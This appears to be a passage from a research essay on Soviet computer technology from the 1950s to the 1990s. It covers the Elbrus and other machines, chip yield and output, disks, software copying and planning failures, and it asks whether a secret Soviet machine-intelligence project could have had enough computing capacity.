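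The gap was smaller on real programs than at peak speed. If half the arithmetic in a program suits a vector machine and runs at 100 million operations a second, while the other half runs at 1 million, the slow half takes nearly all the time and the program averages just under 2 million. Engineers therefore compare machines on a set of test programs and take the harmonic mean of the speeds, which gives slow programs their proper weight. On 24 such tests from the Livermore laboratory in California, one Elbrus-2 processor averaged 2.7 million floating-point operations a second. A processor of the Cray X-MP, the successor to the Cray-1, averaged 15.3 million, which was less than six times as fast, although its peak speed was 22 times as high.

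Scaling those results back to the older machines suggests that a Cray-1 would have been around forty times as fast as a single-processor Elbrus-1 on mixed scientific work. This is an estimate, since nobody seems to have run the same programs on both. Comparing plain operations is simpler, and the result is no better for the Elbrus-1. With all ten processors, it would have equalled the Control Data machine of 1969, and the CIA had never heard of anyone receiving that configuration.

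The numbers of machines, however, were similar. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had built between five and ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while Cray Research delivered an average of seven a year from 1976 to 1984. Soviet supercomputers fell short almost entirely in speed, whereas the shortfall in minicomputers was mostly in quantity.

A customer could wait years for a working Elbrus. In 1978 the Estonian Academy of Sciences announced that it would have an Elbrus-1 by the end of 1980, but by the end of 1981 only some of the parts had arrived. A two-processor machine began running in Tallinn in 1986, after the Estonians had bought a cooling station from Finland. It had about 70 megabytes of disk and drum storage in total, and its owners used it rather infrequently. Wolcott thought this might be an extreme case and reported that customers with good maintenance staff had some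 success. But a comparison based on first deliveries would date the Elbrus-1 to about 1980 and leave out Tallinn's six-year wait.

### After the 1985 report

The CIA had correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would have no supercomputer before 1985 and that the first would probably be the Elbrus-2. A two-processor Elbrus-2 passed its state tests in 1985, a ten-processor one began operating in February 1986, and full production began in 1987. With ten processors it reached 125 million operations a second on the mix. Its calculated peak of 94 million floating-point operations a second was well below that of the Cray-1, which was by then ten years old.

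The Elbrus-2 also broke down often. In the official tests, each processor ran for an average of 92 hours between failures, so a machine with ten processors would have lost one about every nine hours. It could drop a failed processor and carry on with the others, and a trained technician could usually repair the fault in under an hour. Still, one user told Wolcott that running jobs on it was "nerve-wracking." Reliability became acceptable only in 1989, when better chips went into production.

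The table lists the main Soviet high-speed machines. The dates and speeds come from Wolcott, except for the Elbrus-1's ratings, which come from a brochure. The estimate of how many Elbrus-1s the institute's factories built comes from the CIA.

| Machine | State tests | Rated speed per second | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 | 1967 | 1 million operations | About 355 |
| AS-6 | In use by 1975 | 5 million operations | About 15 |
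| Elbrus-1 | 1979 | 1.5 million operations (one processor), 12 million (ten) | 5 to 10 a year |
| Elbrus-2 | 1985 | 125 million operations, or 94 million floating-point at peak (ten processors) | Over 200 processors by 1992 |
| Elektronika SSBIS | 1989 | 250 million floating-point operations at peak | About 5 by the end of 1991 |
| MKP | About the end of 1992 | 600 million floating-point operations at peak | 4 |

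The Elektronika SSBIS, which Western specialists nicknamed the Red Cray, was the first of these to exceed the Cray-1's peak speed, thirteen years after the Cray-1 appeared. Its designers had started in 1980 and chosen a Cray-like design because they thought it would be quick to build. The MKP, a more original vector machine from the institute that built the Elbrus, found almost no buyers in the collapsing economy, and the factory made none in 1992. Its sister project, the Elbrus-3, was meant to reach 11 billion floating-point operations a second with 16 processors, but in 1993 engineers were still finishing a prototype of one processor.

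Soviet scientists did most of their computing on less prestigious machines. The institute sold between 60 and 100 units of a processor that ran BESM-6 programs about three times as fast as the original, and factories built about 200 of the PS-2000, a cheap parallel machine for oil and gas exploration. The PS-2000 also shows how Soviet ratings could mislead. Its theoretical speed was 200 million operations a second, but the CIA gave more credit to a Soviet article reporting that the machine had halved the time of a modelling problem previously run on a minicomputer.

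### How many computers each country had

According to a popular comparison, the Soviet Union had about 10,000 computers in 1986 and the United States had 1.3 million. Hackaday's *A Look Back at the USSR Computer Industry* (2022) repeats these numbers from a video by the YouTube channel Asianometry. Neither number can be a count of all computers.

Older estimates already exceed the Soviet one. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union made 5,200 computers from 1955 to 1969 and about 800 in 1970, while the United States made 90,000 and about 16,000 in the same periods. The Soviet total through 1969 is close to the 5,500 in the January 1970 census. *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (Gilbert 1980), a study by a US Army captain, put the installed stock at more than 25,000 in 1976 and output at more than 5,000 a year. Even with no growth in output, the country would have had about 75,000 computers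 by 1986 if none had been scrapped.

Gilbert's figures may be too high. The Soviet plan for 1971–75 called for computer production to rise 2.6 times. From the CIA's starting point, that would mean only about 2,100 machines in 1975. Gilbert may have included small machines that others left out. But even at the planned rate, cumulative output would have passed 10,000 in 1974. The popular figure could be right only if it covers a narrower class, such as mainframes, and Hackaday does not mention any such limit.

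The American figure has the same fault. Wellman gives 38.4 million computers of all types in operation in the United States at the end of 1987, most of which must have been personal computers. He is unreliable on some Soviet machines (he describes the BESM-6 as a collection of imported parts running at ten million operations a second), but an American total was far easier to check. The Soviet Union planned to have 1.1 million microcomputers by 1990, and in 1986 the official in charge still spoke of making tens of thousands of computers a year.

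The best available estimate for the mid-1980s is therefore several tens of thousands of Soviet computers and more than 30 million American ones, a ratio of several hundred to one. The 1.3 million in the popular comparison may be American machines larger than a personal computer, though this is a guess. If so, the ratio for larger machines was closer to seventeen to one, similar to the ratio of twenty to one in annual output in 1970. The Soviet Union would then have roughly held its place in the kinds of computer that existed in 1970 but almost entirely missed out on personal computers.

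Counts of this sort give a desktop machine the same weight as a BESM-6. Small scientific models such as the Nairi, the Promin and the Mir made up more than a quarter of the computers that the CIA estimated Soviet factories had made by 1970. The agency compared the Mir-1, which cost 50,000 rubles, to a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator that could do nearly the same job for $5,000. Kitov's count of 1967 might be low because it left out such machines.

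The CIA traced 1,220 Soviet installations and found that almost half were in scientific research institutes. If that sample was typical, Soviet researchers had around 3,000 computers in 1970, most of them small, and a favoured laboratory was much better off than the national ratio implies.

The top speed of its computers would limit the size of the programs a secret machine-intelligence project could run, but because most attempts in such research fail, the project would also need machine time for many of them. By 1989 Soviet factories had made about 100 Elbrus-2 processors, half of which went into five ten-processor installations. If the government had seized all five, the project would have had a combined peak of 470 million floating-point operations a second, slightly less than that of three Cray-1s. On mixed programs, where the Elbrus did relatively better, the five might have equalled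 a dozen Cray-1s, or less than two years of Cray Research's output. The government would have had to turn away users including the nuclear weapons designers at Arzamas-16 and the controllers of the Soviet space programme. A similar project in 1968 could have had a computer between a third and half as fast as the CDC 6600, so the capacity premise was much easier to defend then than twenty years later.

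## Chips, disks and software

Poor components delayed the ES-1060, made the Elbrus-2 unreliable and caused much of the Soviet lag in complete computers. Chips, disks and software lagged by different amounts and for different reasons. A secret project with priority access to the country's resources could have overcome some of these shortages much more easily than others.

### Why yield rises with volume

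A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying many transistors, which act as electrical switches, and the metal lines that join them. A factory makes hundreds at once, in five main steps:

1. Workers grow very pure silicon into a single crystal and saw it into thin round wafers.
2. They coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film and shine light through a mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the circuit.
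3. They etch the pattern into the surface and heat the wafer in a furnace, where traces of other elements soak into the exposed silicon and change how it conducts.
4. They repeat this with a new mask for each layer, lining it up with the last one to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, and then add the metal lines.
5. They test each circuit, cut the wafer into chips, throw away the failures and seal the rest in packages.

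A chip factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. A speck of dust, a badly aligned mask or an uneven furnace can ruin a circuit. The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) describes East German furnaces that ran so poorly that a factory stopped using them, and East German mask-alignment equipment that was a main cause of low yields.

If flaws fall at random and a circuit has *d* fatal flaws on average, the yield, or share of circuits with no fatal flaw, is e^(−d), where e is about 2.718. An average of one flaw gives a yield of 37 per cent, and an average of four gives less than 2 per cent. Larger circuits have more flaws on average, so a factory with dirty air or poor masks can make small circuits fairly well but very few working large ones.

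To raise the yield, engineers have to find out which step causes the flaws, and they need to make a lot of chips to do that. The CIA reported in its 1985 assessment that large American manufacturers credited much of their success to high volume, because making so many chips quickly showed them which steps spoiled the most.

Suppose an engineer changes a furnace setting, hoping to raise the yield from 20 to 22 per cent. Confirming the improvement by the usual statistical standards takes about 6,500 chips at each setting, if flaws strike chips independently. A factory making a million chips a year can run the test in less than five days, but one making 10,000 a year needs about 16 months, and by then its competitors may be making a different chip.

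### Soviet output from the first transistors to 1972

The Soviet Union began series production of transistors in the middle of 1956, only four years after the United States, according to the CIA's *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR* (1959). Tsvetov, a Soviet engineer, also gave 1956 as the year in an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013). His employer, the Svetlana works in Leningrad, began its semiconductor work early that year and was the first in the country to mass-produce transistors.

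The CIA estimated that Soviet factories made 4.5 million transistors in 1958 and American factories made 47 million. The United States had made 3.6 million in 1955, so the Soviet Union was about three years behind in volume. It was also two to four years behind in introducing new types. The CIA's analysts thought that most of the Soviet transistors went into training and prototypes, because few factories were yet building equipment that used them. With diodes included, the 1958 totals were 24.5 million Soviet devices and 132 million American ones.

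After that, good figures are lacking. The CIA (1966) noted that the Soviet government had published no unit figures for semiconductors since 1961. The trade magazine Electronics (1965) found no useful number on electronics in a Soviet statistical yearbook of more than 700 pages. A popular account on vak's blog (2024) gives 200 million Soviet semiconductors and 1.36 billion American ones for 1964, but cites no source.

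Earlier and later CIA estimates provide a rough check on the popular Soviet figure. The CIA's first study put Soviet output of silicon and germanium devices at 37.5 million for 1959, and the totals in its 1974 memorandum imply about 1.12 billion transistors and diodes in 1972. At a steady rate of growth, output would have been about 140 million in 1964, or about 190 million if the 1959 figure should also include older devices such as selenium rectifiers. The popular figure is therefore plausible, perhaps a little high, but no one can trace it to an actual count.

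The CIA estimated that about two-thirds of the growth in Soviet electronics during the seven years to 1965 came from adding workers, whereas American growth came mainly from better machinery and management. Adding workers probably did little to improve yield. Soviet component factories relied heavily on hand labour, which is a handicap in making transistors and a worse one in making chips, because people carry dust and their work varies.

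Historians disagree about when Soviet chips fell behind. Malashevich and Malashevich (2011) judged in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that the first products of the Soviet Union's main chip centre, near Moscow, matched the world level and that the lag came later. But at the end of 1965 *Electronics* reported that Soviet civilian equipment did not yet use chips, and in 1971 the CIA found that the industry still could not supply enough of them to start mass-producing computers that used them. Both views may be right, because a good laboratory can match the best chip of the day years before a factory can make it by the million.

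The CIA estimated that in 1972 the Soviet Union produced 45 million monolithic chips, which have the whole circuit in one piece of silicon, and 40 million simpler hybrids, which join separate components on a small base. The country's civilian computers and calculators needed 8 million at most. The armed forces did not seem to need many either, since some of their recent equipment still contained transistors and even vacuum tubes. The analysts concluded that only a fraction of the 85 million chips probably worked.

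This argument is weak where it relies on military demand, which the Soviet government hid. But the analysts also had a report from the production line of one of the first Ryads that the factory had to strip parts from three computers to get one working properly.

### One processor on several chips

Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971. Soviet versions of later American models followed after four to seven years, although the CIA's summary gave the range as four to six. The counterparts of Intel's 8088 and General Instrument's CP-1600 came four years after the originals, and those of Intel's 8085 and Motorola's 10800 came seven years after. By 1984 Soviet factories had multi-chip 16-bit processors in regular production and were making single-chip ones in small numbers.

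These dates understate the Soviet lag. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) warned that Soviet microprocessors "seldom approach the performance of US counterparts", so the Soviet Union waited longer for an equally good chip.

More than half of the 20 Soviet types that the CIA identified were bit-slice devices. Each bit-slice chip handles only a few binary digits, so designers combine several to make a full processor. American companies also sold bit-slice chips, for very fast circuits that needed too much space and power for a whole processor to fit on one chip. But Soviet factories also used the method for metal-oxide-semiconductor circuits, which can be packed much more tightly. According to the CIA, nobody in the West or Japan did this, because it was inefficient.

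Dividing a processor among several chips made sense for a factory whose wafers had many flaws. If a wafer has room for 100 complete processors, with an average of four fatal flaws in each, about two processors will work. If the designer divides each processor into four equal chips, the same wafer holds 400 chips with an average of one flaw each. About 147 of them work, enough for 36 processors, a nearly twentyfold gain. In a cleaner factory, with an average of one flaw per complete processor, the same change only about doubles output, from 37 processors to 77, and the maker has to package four chips per processor instead of one.

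The analysts also concluded that the Soviet preference for bit-slice chips came from weak fabrication. A processor spread over several chips is larger and more expensive than one on a single chip, and has more connections that can fail. Soviet chip design was better than Soviet fabrication. An American company that examined a K587 microprocessor in 1978 found evidence of original Soviet work, and even when engineers copied American designs, they had to adapt them to suit their own factories.

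Soviet military engineers made up for unreliable parts by using more of them. Their intercontinental missiles each carried three computers, while the American Minuteman and MX each carried one. Individual computers had failed during test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the three-computer system did.

The gap in output was much wider than the gap in introduction dates. Companies in the non-Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, according to an American market research firm. On fragmentary evidence, the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. In 1958 the United States had made about ten transistors for every Soviet one. The 1983 ratio is larger partly because it compares the Soviet Union with the whole non-Communist world rather than the United States alone, but that can hardly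 explain an increase of tenfold or more.

If Soviet output had been spread evenly over 20 types, it would have been between 3,000 and 30,000 chips of each type a year. The CIA called this range of types judicious, since it let Soviet military designers choose among chips that differed in speed, power consumption, cost and resistance to radiation. But it also meant that each production line made fewer chips, so its engineers had fewer failures to learn from. An American maker with a popular chip could learn more in a month than the engineers on some of these Soviet lines could in several years.

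Prices are also evidence of a Soviet lag, though officials set them. Wellman reports that the director of an institute in Novosibirsk said Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere. In 1984 the Agat, a Soviet personal computer modelled on the Apple, was quoted for export at $17,000, about ten times the price of the original. The Soviet Union gave up mass-producing the Agat because of high costs and poor quality.

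### Memory

Memory chips had the shortest lag, three to five years. Soviet buyers could get enough 16-kilobit chips, each holding about 16,000 binary digits, by the middle of 1980. Soviet factories were probably making samples of the 64-kilobit chip soon afterwards. By 1984 American and Japanese companies were producing 256-kilobit chips, which the CIA did not expect from Soviet factories until late in the decade. The CIA thought differences in quality and quantity would add at least several years to the lag.

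The Soviet lag was probably shorter in memory chips than in microprocessors because a memory chip repeats one small cell thousands of times. This leaves less design to copy, and almost all the difficulty is in fabrication. Soviet publications suggested a longer lag in read-only memory, which stores permanent instructions.

The Soviet Union kept using older kinds of memory for longer. The first Ryad-2 mainframes stored data in tiny magnetic rings called cores, and got memory chips only in the early 1980s. Soviet cores were about five years behind American ones in how small factories could make them.

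The Soviet Union also bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires and withstands radiation well. The Japanese handed it over in Yerevan in December 1976, the year they stopped making such memory themselves. The factory's rated capacity was 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than one megabyte and under 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The equipment worked, but output was low because the Soviet metal used to make the memory was not good enough.

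### Disks and tapes

A computer's internal memory was small and expensive, so programs and data had to be kept on disks until needed. In a disk drive, a head floats about a thousandth of a millimetre above a spinning magnetic plate and reads or writes data. Making a drive takes clean air, precise machining and a very smooth magnetic coating, and skill with chips helps little with the last two.

The Soviet Union was about ten years behind in high-performance disks. It announced its own 200-megabyte drive, the ES-5080, about ten years after IBM's equivalent and four years after Bulgaria began making one in small numbers. Three other Soviet or Bulgarian drives in the CIA's comparison lagged by seven to ten years. Soviet and Bulgarian engineers did adopt some mechanical improvements quickly, such as the voice-coil motor that moves the head.

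A slow disk limits how much a faster processor can speed up a job. Suppose a job needs an hour of calculation and an hour of waiting for data. A processor ten times as fast cuts the calculation to six minutes, but the job still takes 66 minutes instead of 120. Even an infinitely fast processor could only halve the original time. The operating system can switch to another job during the wait, but that job may have to wait too if it needs the same disks.

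Western engineers believed that a computer using Soviet disks would gain little from running faster than about 5 million operations a second. A four-processor Elbrus-1 would have exceeded that speed, according to its brochure. The CIA thought that poor disks were slowing or preventing many uses of the Elbrus-1 and would also limit any Ryad more powerful than the existing top model.

As early as 1971, the CIA found that the BESM-6 could not work at full capacity because it had too little internal memory, no disks, poor tape drives and tape, and slow input and output equipment. Peripherals caused most breakdowns of Soviet computers. Their failures also delayed new designs, because engineers could hardly test a processor when the equipment connected to it kept breaking down. The agency traced the trouble to weak precision engineering, which also made Soviet typewriters some of the most old-fashioned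 in the world.

Magnetic tape, which offices and laboratories used for long-term storage, looked even worse. In 1984 the best tape drives in Comecon stored 1,600 bits per inch of tape and moved 189 kilobytes a second, which IBM's drives had done in 1966. The CIA called this an 18-year difference, which is the age of the technology that customers still had to use. The lag in first delivery may have been shorter, because the Comecon drives may have been on sale for years by 1984.

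Copying a full 200-megabyte disk to tape would have taken about 18 minutes on the best Comecon tape drive and less than three on a type of American drive available since 1973.

The Soviet Union had some chance of avoiding the problem altogether through optical computing and optical storage, which uses light to read data. It was investing heavily in both. The CIA put the chance of a major breakthrough in such fields at about even, and thought a breakthrough might make up for some weaknesses in uses such as missile defence. This forecast was generous, because the industry had struggled with ordinary disks and would still have needed a factory able to make any new device.

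### Software

The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in large multiuser and real-time software. Multiuser systems serve many people at the same time, and real-time systems have to respond within a fixed time, for example to follow an aircraft on radar. Both are hard to write because many things happen at once and the errors depend on timing.

For personal computers, the Soviet software industry had "virtually no experience", the CIA found in its study of computer education.

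Most of the operating systems on the main Soviet machines were American. By 1984 Soviet users apparently had most of the system software that IBM released before 1978, sometimes under new names. The main exception was MVS, IBM's operating system for its large mainframes. The SM-4 minicomputer could run DEC's RSX-11M. UNIX, which American programmers first wrote for DEC minicomputers, was also available.

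These copies solved a serious compatibility problem. In 1971 the CIA described Soviet computers so dependent on handwork that two machines of the same model could have different circuits and be unable to run the same program. No two Ural-2s were exactly alike. Customers often had to repair their own machines, which created more variants. A program written at one institute might therefore be useless at another. The Ryad and SM families gave Soviet programmers many similar machines for the first time, as well as a large stock of American programs.

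But copied programs could not meet every need. No American company sold software for a Soviet radar network or a Soviet ministry's accounts, so Soviet programmers had to write it, and they were scarce. They earned less than other technical staff and had poor tools. Secrecy kept institutes from sharing their routines, so several might write the same one. Most Soviet shortages fell on ordinary users, but the shortage of programmers also affected the state's highest-priority projects. The CIA thought there might be too few experienced programmers with security clearance to finish all the priority military projects on time.

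The other weakness of Soviet software was the lack of feedback from users. Large programs always contain errors that their programmers miss and users find. American manufacturers collected reports of these errors, sent out corrections and helped customers form groups to exchange programs. In 1971 the CIA found that Soviet factories did none of this. They mostly supplied no library of basic programs, and their manuals were superficial and full of mistakes. In 1985 feedback was still poor or non-existent, according to people who had dealt with Soviet programmers. An error that an American company would have corrected once could persist in hundreds of Soviet installations, or each might correct it differently.

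### Copying a program and copying a chip

The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to figure out how an American microprocessor worked and reproduce it. Even a novice with one copy of a program could start making more copies immediately.

A tape holds a complete program, so if a compatible computer reads it correctly, the program runs just as it did in America. A chip contains its circuit but doesn't show how it was made. Engineers can remove the layers one at a time, photograph them and trace the connections between thousands of transistors, but they still do not know how hot the furnace was, how pure the chemicals were or which steps gave the original maker trouble. They have to redraw the circuit for their own equipment, make new masks and then raise the share of working chips from almost nothing.

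Soviet microprocessors came four to seven years after the American ones, and reverse engineering explains only part of that delay. If the chips that were quickest to analyse also appeared soonest after their originals, obtaining the original and getting a Soviet version into production took about three more years. Copying also produces outdated chips if it takes longer than the gap between generations. If the leading company releases a new generation every three years and copying takes five, each original has already been replaced by the time its copy appears.

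Copying software did not close the gap, probably because Soviet computers were too far behind to run the newest versions. In 1984, the newest IBM system software in general use in the Soviet Union was about seven years old, and Soviet mainframes were seven to eight years behind as well. If a program takes a day to copy, the software lag could in principle have been only a few months. But new operating systems need more memory, larger disks and new processor instructions, and a stolen copy is useless without them. DEC's software for its 32-bit VAX, for example, could be of little use until a Soviet factory had built a similar machine.

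Comecon programmers could run copies of IBM's operating systems, but they had to trace faults in the code without help from the people who wrote it. Meanwhile, IBM's own staff were already working on the next version.

### Which lags held back the others

The table ranks the parts from shortest lag to longest, using the CIA's estimates for about 1984. The causes and effects are partly inferences from the evidence above.

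| Part | Soviet lag | Main causes | Effect on other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years | Low yield | Smaller programs and more waiting for disks |
| Microprocessors | 4–7 years | Low yield and volume | Larger, less reliable computers and instruments |
| Large multiuser and real-time software | 5–10 years | Late hardware, too few programmers, little feedback | Poor use of the machines available |
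| High-performance disks | About 10 years | Weak precision engineering | Fast processors left waiting |
| Tape drives | Best design equal to IBM's of 1966 | Weak precision engineering, poor tape | Slow transfer and storage of data |

The lag in chips was among the shortest, but it did the most to cause the others. Every processor, memory and disk controller needed chips, and so did the equipment for making better chips. The CIA's *USSR*, a study of electronic instruments in the mid-1970s, estimated that Soviet instruments were about ten years behind Western ones, mainly because they lacked modern semiconductors. Chip factories need such instruments to find out why their chips fail. The chip testers that Comecon countries built for themselves were mostly simple, hand-operated machines that could identify a faulty chip but gave little information about the fault. Computer-aided design had a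 similar circular problem, since engineers needed good computers to design the chips for better ones.

Disks come second. Better chips would not have made a smoother disk or a more accurate motor, and without good disks, faster processors would have helped only a little. Software comes third because so much of its lag came from the hardware. If Soviet factories had suddenly been able to build IBM's latest mainframe, programmers could have run its latest operating system within weeks. The shortage of skilled programmers would have remained and worsened as the number of computers grew.

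Some of these limits would have affected a secret project less than the rest of the economy. If only two chips on a wafer worked, the project could have taken both and left everyone else to wait. In 1959 the CIA already expected the armed forces to get the best transistors, while those that failed military tests went into radios and hearing aids. Low yields would then have been very expensive for the country but would not have slowed the project's own computers. The project could also have bought Bulgarian disks years before Soviet ones were available. But even with priority, it could not have got Soviet factories to supply a generation of chips they had not learned to make, and it would have had to compete with the missile and radar programmes for the same few programmers.

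## Why the gap opened and whether it could have closed

There are two competing explanations for the Soviet lag. One is that the Soviet Union had a strong computing tradition of its own and abandoned it in the late 1960s to copy IBM. The other is that the planned economy would have held back any design, Soviet or American. The argument that the Soviet Union was too far behind for an AI arms race is much stronger if the second explanation is right, because under the first, other ministers might have chosen differently and kept the country close to the United States.

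### The case for the abandoned tradition

Malinovsky (2010), a Kiev computer engineer, gives the fullest statement of the first explanation in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. It centers on Bashir Rameev, chief designer of the Ural computers in Penza. According to Malinovsky, Rameev's draft plan for a family of compatible machines appeared a year and a half before IBM published a similar one. By 1967 Penza also had a model built with chips. Malinovsky thinks that moving the whole family to chips would have given the country an advanced unified system of its own.

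In October 1967 Rameev and Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, wrote to the Ministry of the Radio Industry to object to copying IBM. The System/360 dated from 1963–64, so copying it meant building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s. They wanted a Soviet design that took account of foreign work, and they warned that copying would end Soviet development. That January, Glushkov had been the only opponent when a joint commission voted for the IBM design.

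The final choice came almost three years later, and by then the main alternative was the British company ICL. It wanted allies against IBM, and had offered full documentation of its System 4, help from its specialists and joint work on the next generation of computers. Rameev took the notes when the ministry met on 18 December 1969. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who favoured ICL, said that mastering IBM's operating system without IBM's help would take 2,200 man-years and a staff of 700, which works out to about three years. His opponents answered that switching to ICL would waste the work already done with the East Germans and cause a delay of one to two years. The minister, Valery Kalmykov, ruled out ICL. Sulim resigned, and Rameev asked to leave his post.

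V. K. Levin, who had run the Ryad pilot project, defends the decision in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He considers the quarrel over IBM and ICL unimportant because the two designs were similar. In his account, nobody in the country was seriously trying to write a large operating system, and the leading institutes were busy with the machines they already had. Lebedev's institute, which got the first commission for the new family, produced a report of some fifty pages. Rameev's institute was overloaded, and Glushkov was more interested in automated management. But Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals. The government never provided the foreign currency for ICL or Siemens licences in time.

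Levin was defending his own project, but Malinovsky's main witness was the man who had lost the argument. Malinovsky's figures from a 1991 study by Rameev are more useful than either man's memories. At the start of 1989 the Soviet Union had 13,613 general-purpose computers, and a quarter of them were ES-1022s, whose IBM counterpart dated from 1965. The country was certainly still using very old designs, but a shortage of new machines would have kept old ones in use wherever the designs came from.

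Shilov disputes the premise of the first explanation. He thinks the public and much of the literature exaggerate the "golden age" of Soviet computing, partly because journalists have written most of its history from interviews with the designers. Secret reviews from the time are much more negative. In April 1953 the bureau that built the Strela called the pace of Soviet development unsatisfactory, and blamed too little research and too little factory capacity. It was supposed to produce nine more machines by 1955, but had produced only seven by 1957. The 1955 review was no more favourable, and nobody was copying IBM yet. Shilov does count the BESM-6 as a world-level achievement, but he attributes the lag to causes common to all Soviet industries. He recalls that at a meeting on military computing in about 1979, a leading researcher described it as a positive trend that the rate of falling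 behind had stabilised.

The later record also counts against the first explanation, because Soviet designers never stopped making their own machines. The Elbrus-1 was not a copy of any IBM computer, yet when it passed its state tests in 1979 it could at best match the speed of an American machine from 1969. The minicomputers copied from DEC and Hewlett-Packard mostly came four to six years after the originals. If copying had caused the lag, the Elbrus should have been less far behind than these copies. The comparison is not quite fair, since the fastest computers are the hardest to build and the Ryad programme took up factories that the Elbrus's designers could have used. Still, these results give little reason to think that Soviet computer design was healthy and would have done well if left alone.

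### What the government ordered in December 1967

Writers who blame the gap on the choice of IBM usually point to a government decree of 30 December 1967. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) calls this the "make-or-take" decision, a term used by the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, and describes a vote to divert resources from Soviet research to foreign licences and hardware. She quotes Sulim, who later concluded that the country had two possible paths and chose the wrong one.

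Researchers could not read the decree itself until 2025. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) shows that it ordered a large expansion of Soviet production. Factories were to make 4,291 computers in 1968–70, nearly all existing Soviet models such as the BESM-6, the Ural and the Minsk. By 1975 the country was to have made 24,300 computers, built 40 new plants and rebuilt 56. The decree also set aside 3 to 4 million roubles in foreign currency for samples of foreign chip-making equipment, which at the official exchange rate was roughly what Sulim expected a single IBM machine to cost.

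The government then failed to pay for the expansion. A Party official reported in June 1969 that funds were 2.8 times smaller than planned. The instrument-making ministry was to get an extra 68 million roubles for construction in 1969–70, but the planners had released only 12 million by September 1969, according to Bodrova and Kalinov (2024), in *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation*. In March 1971 another official said that three of the 12 planned computer plants were nearing completion and that lack of money meant six would not go ahead. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, think the main reason for the shortage was the cost of new oil and gas fields in western Siberia and on the Mangyshlak peninsula.

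These historians still fault the policy of copying, which they think gradually displaced Soviet designs. But their documents suggest that the Soviet Union might have had many more computers, whichever design it chose, if its leaders had ranked computing above oil. The decree had listed the new plants among the "especially important" construction projects, but this did not save them. A secret machine-intelligence project would have needed stronger backing, and it might have got it. Shilov notes that the country did build computers once scientists had convinced the leadership that nuclear weapons and missile defence required them.

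### How the planned economy slowed particular machines

The second explanation needs evidence that the system delayed actual computers, and the first years of the Ryad provide plenty.

Output targets contributed to the gap. In 1971 Soviet factories made computing equipment worth 879 million roubles, 14 per cent more than planned. The Ministry of the Radio Industry beat its own target by 20 per cent, yet it built only 5 of the 20 R-20 computers it was supposed to make. The R-20 was one of the first Ryad models, and the next model was not ready for its official tests. Most of the surplus came from small calculating machines and from parts that factories within a ministry supplied to one another. A rouble's worth of parts counted as much towards the target as a rouble's worth of new mainframes, and was far easier to make.

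The targets also did not require computers to work for their users. In 1972 at least six organisations had new R-20s they could not use because the ministry had delivered them without software. Six of the machines stood idle under the instrument-making ministry and another at the Academy's space research institute. Customers had their own targets for installing computers, but an organisation that missed its target one year got no target the next, and nobody held it responsible for finishing the installation.

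Central planning made shortages hard to work around. The Ministry of the Electronics Industry delivered chips for the first Ryads six to eight months late, which helped delay the R-20 and R-30 by more than a year. In 1972 the R-60, the most powerful model, could not be built because the same ministry had no suitable components ready. An American manufacturer could have tried another supplier. Some of the Soviet Union's partners did so, putting Western chips in their Ryads because Soviet ones cost well above the world price. The CIA thought the inflexibility of central planning hurt new products most, because a plan drawn up in advance cannot allow for their changing designs.

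The separation of design institutes from factories and the rivalry between ministries also caused problems. Levin's bureau in Moscow designed a fast computer called the Vesna but had to hand it to a plant in Minsk, which preferred its own smaller models. He recalls that the plant treated the Vesna as an outsider's design and that production suffered. At Penza, one director ran the institute, the design bureau and the factory, and Rameev had no such difficulty with his Ural computers. The system therefore allowed better arrangements, but they were exceptions. In the early 1980s a new conflict was developing because the electronics ministry had decided to sell its own minicomputers in competition with the instrument-making ministry, which depended on it for chips.

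The ministries that used computers were no more cooperative. Each economic ministry built a separate system to protect its power, according to Kurek's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*.

Secrecy is harder to link to a particular delay. The CIA believed it caused much duplicated work because engineers did not know what others were doing. *What Did the Americans Know?* reports anecdotal evidence that Soviet engineers read RAND's *Soviet Cybernetics Review* to learn about computers in their own country. Secrecy extended even to machines with little to protect. In November 1971 A. S. Frolov, director of the coordinating centre for the Ryad programme, complained to Brezhnev that a trade-fair brochure had printed the new computers' technical details, even though anyone could read about the American model for these computers in a Moscow bookshop.

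The clearest case of weak incentives is the Setun, which Malinovsky presents as an example of native talent. Nikolai Brusentsov and about twenty colleagues at Moscow University finished this small computer in 1958. It used three-valued digits instead of the usual two, which made it simple and reliable, and in its official trials it was in working order 98 per cent of the time. A plant in Kazan was told to mass-produce it, but the price of 27,500 roubles was too low to interest the managers, so they made 15 to 20 a year and stopped after 50. Foreign orders went unfilled because trade officials on fixed salaries gained nothing from a sale. At that rate, production would have ended by the mid-1960s, before the decision to copy IBM.

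### CoCom, purchases and theft

The Soviet Union could have made up for some of these failings with Western equipment, and the West tried to prevent it. The United States and its allies restricted strategic exports through a committee called CoCom, which had more than 500 items on its list, according to *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023). But members could ask for exceptions, and Britain often did so to sell computers.

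In March 1974 the Nixon administration raised the speed above which a computer needed a special licence, but strengthened the checks after a sale. Western inspectors could live in the Soviet Union, visit the machines, and reduce their power if it exceeded the agreed level. Two years later a panel led by J. Fred Bucy argued that US controls focused on the wrong risk. It worried that Soviet engineers would learn to design and make their own advanced equipment by running and maintaining what they bought. It had little fear that they would take a computer apart and copy it, which it thought an inefficient way to learn.

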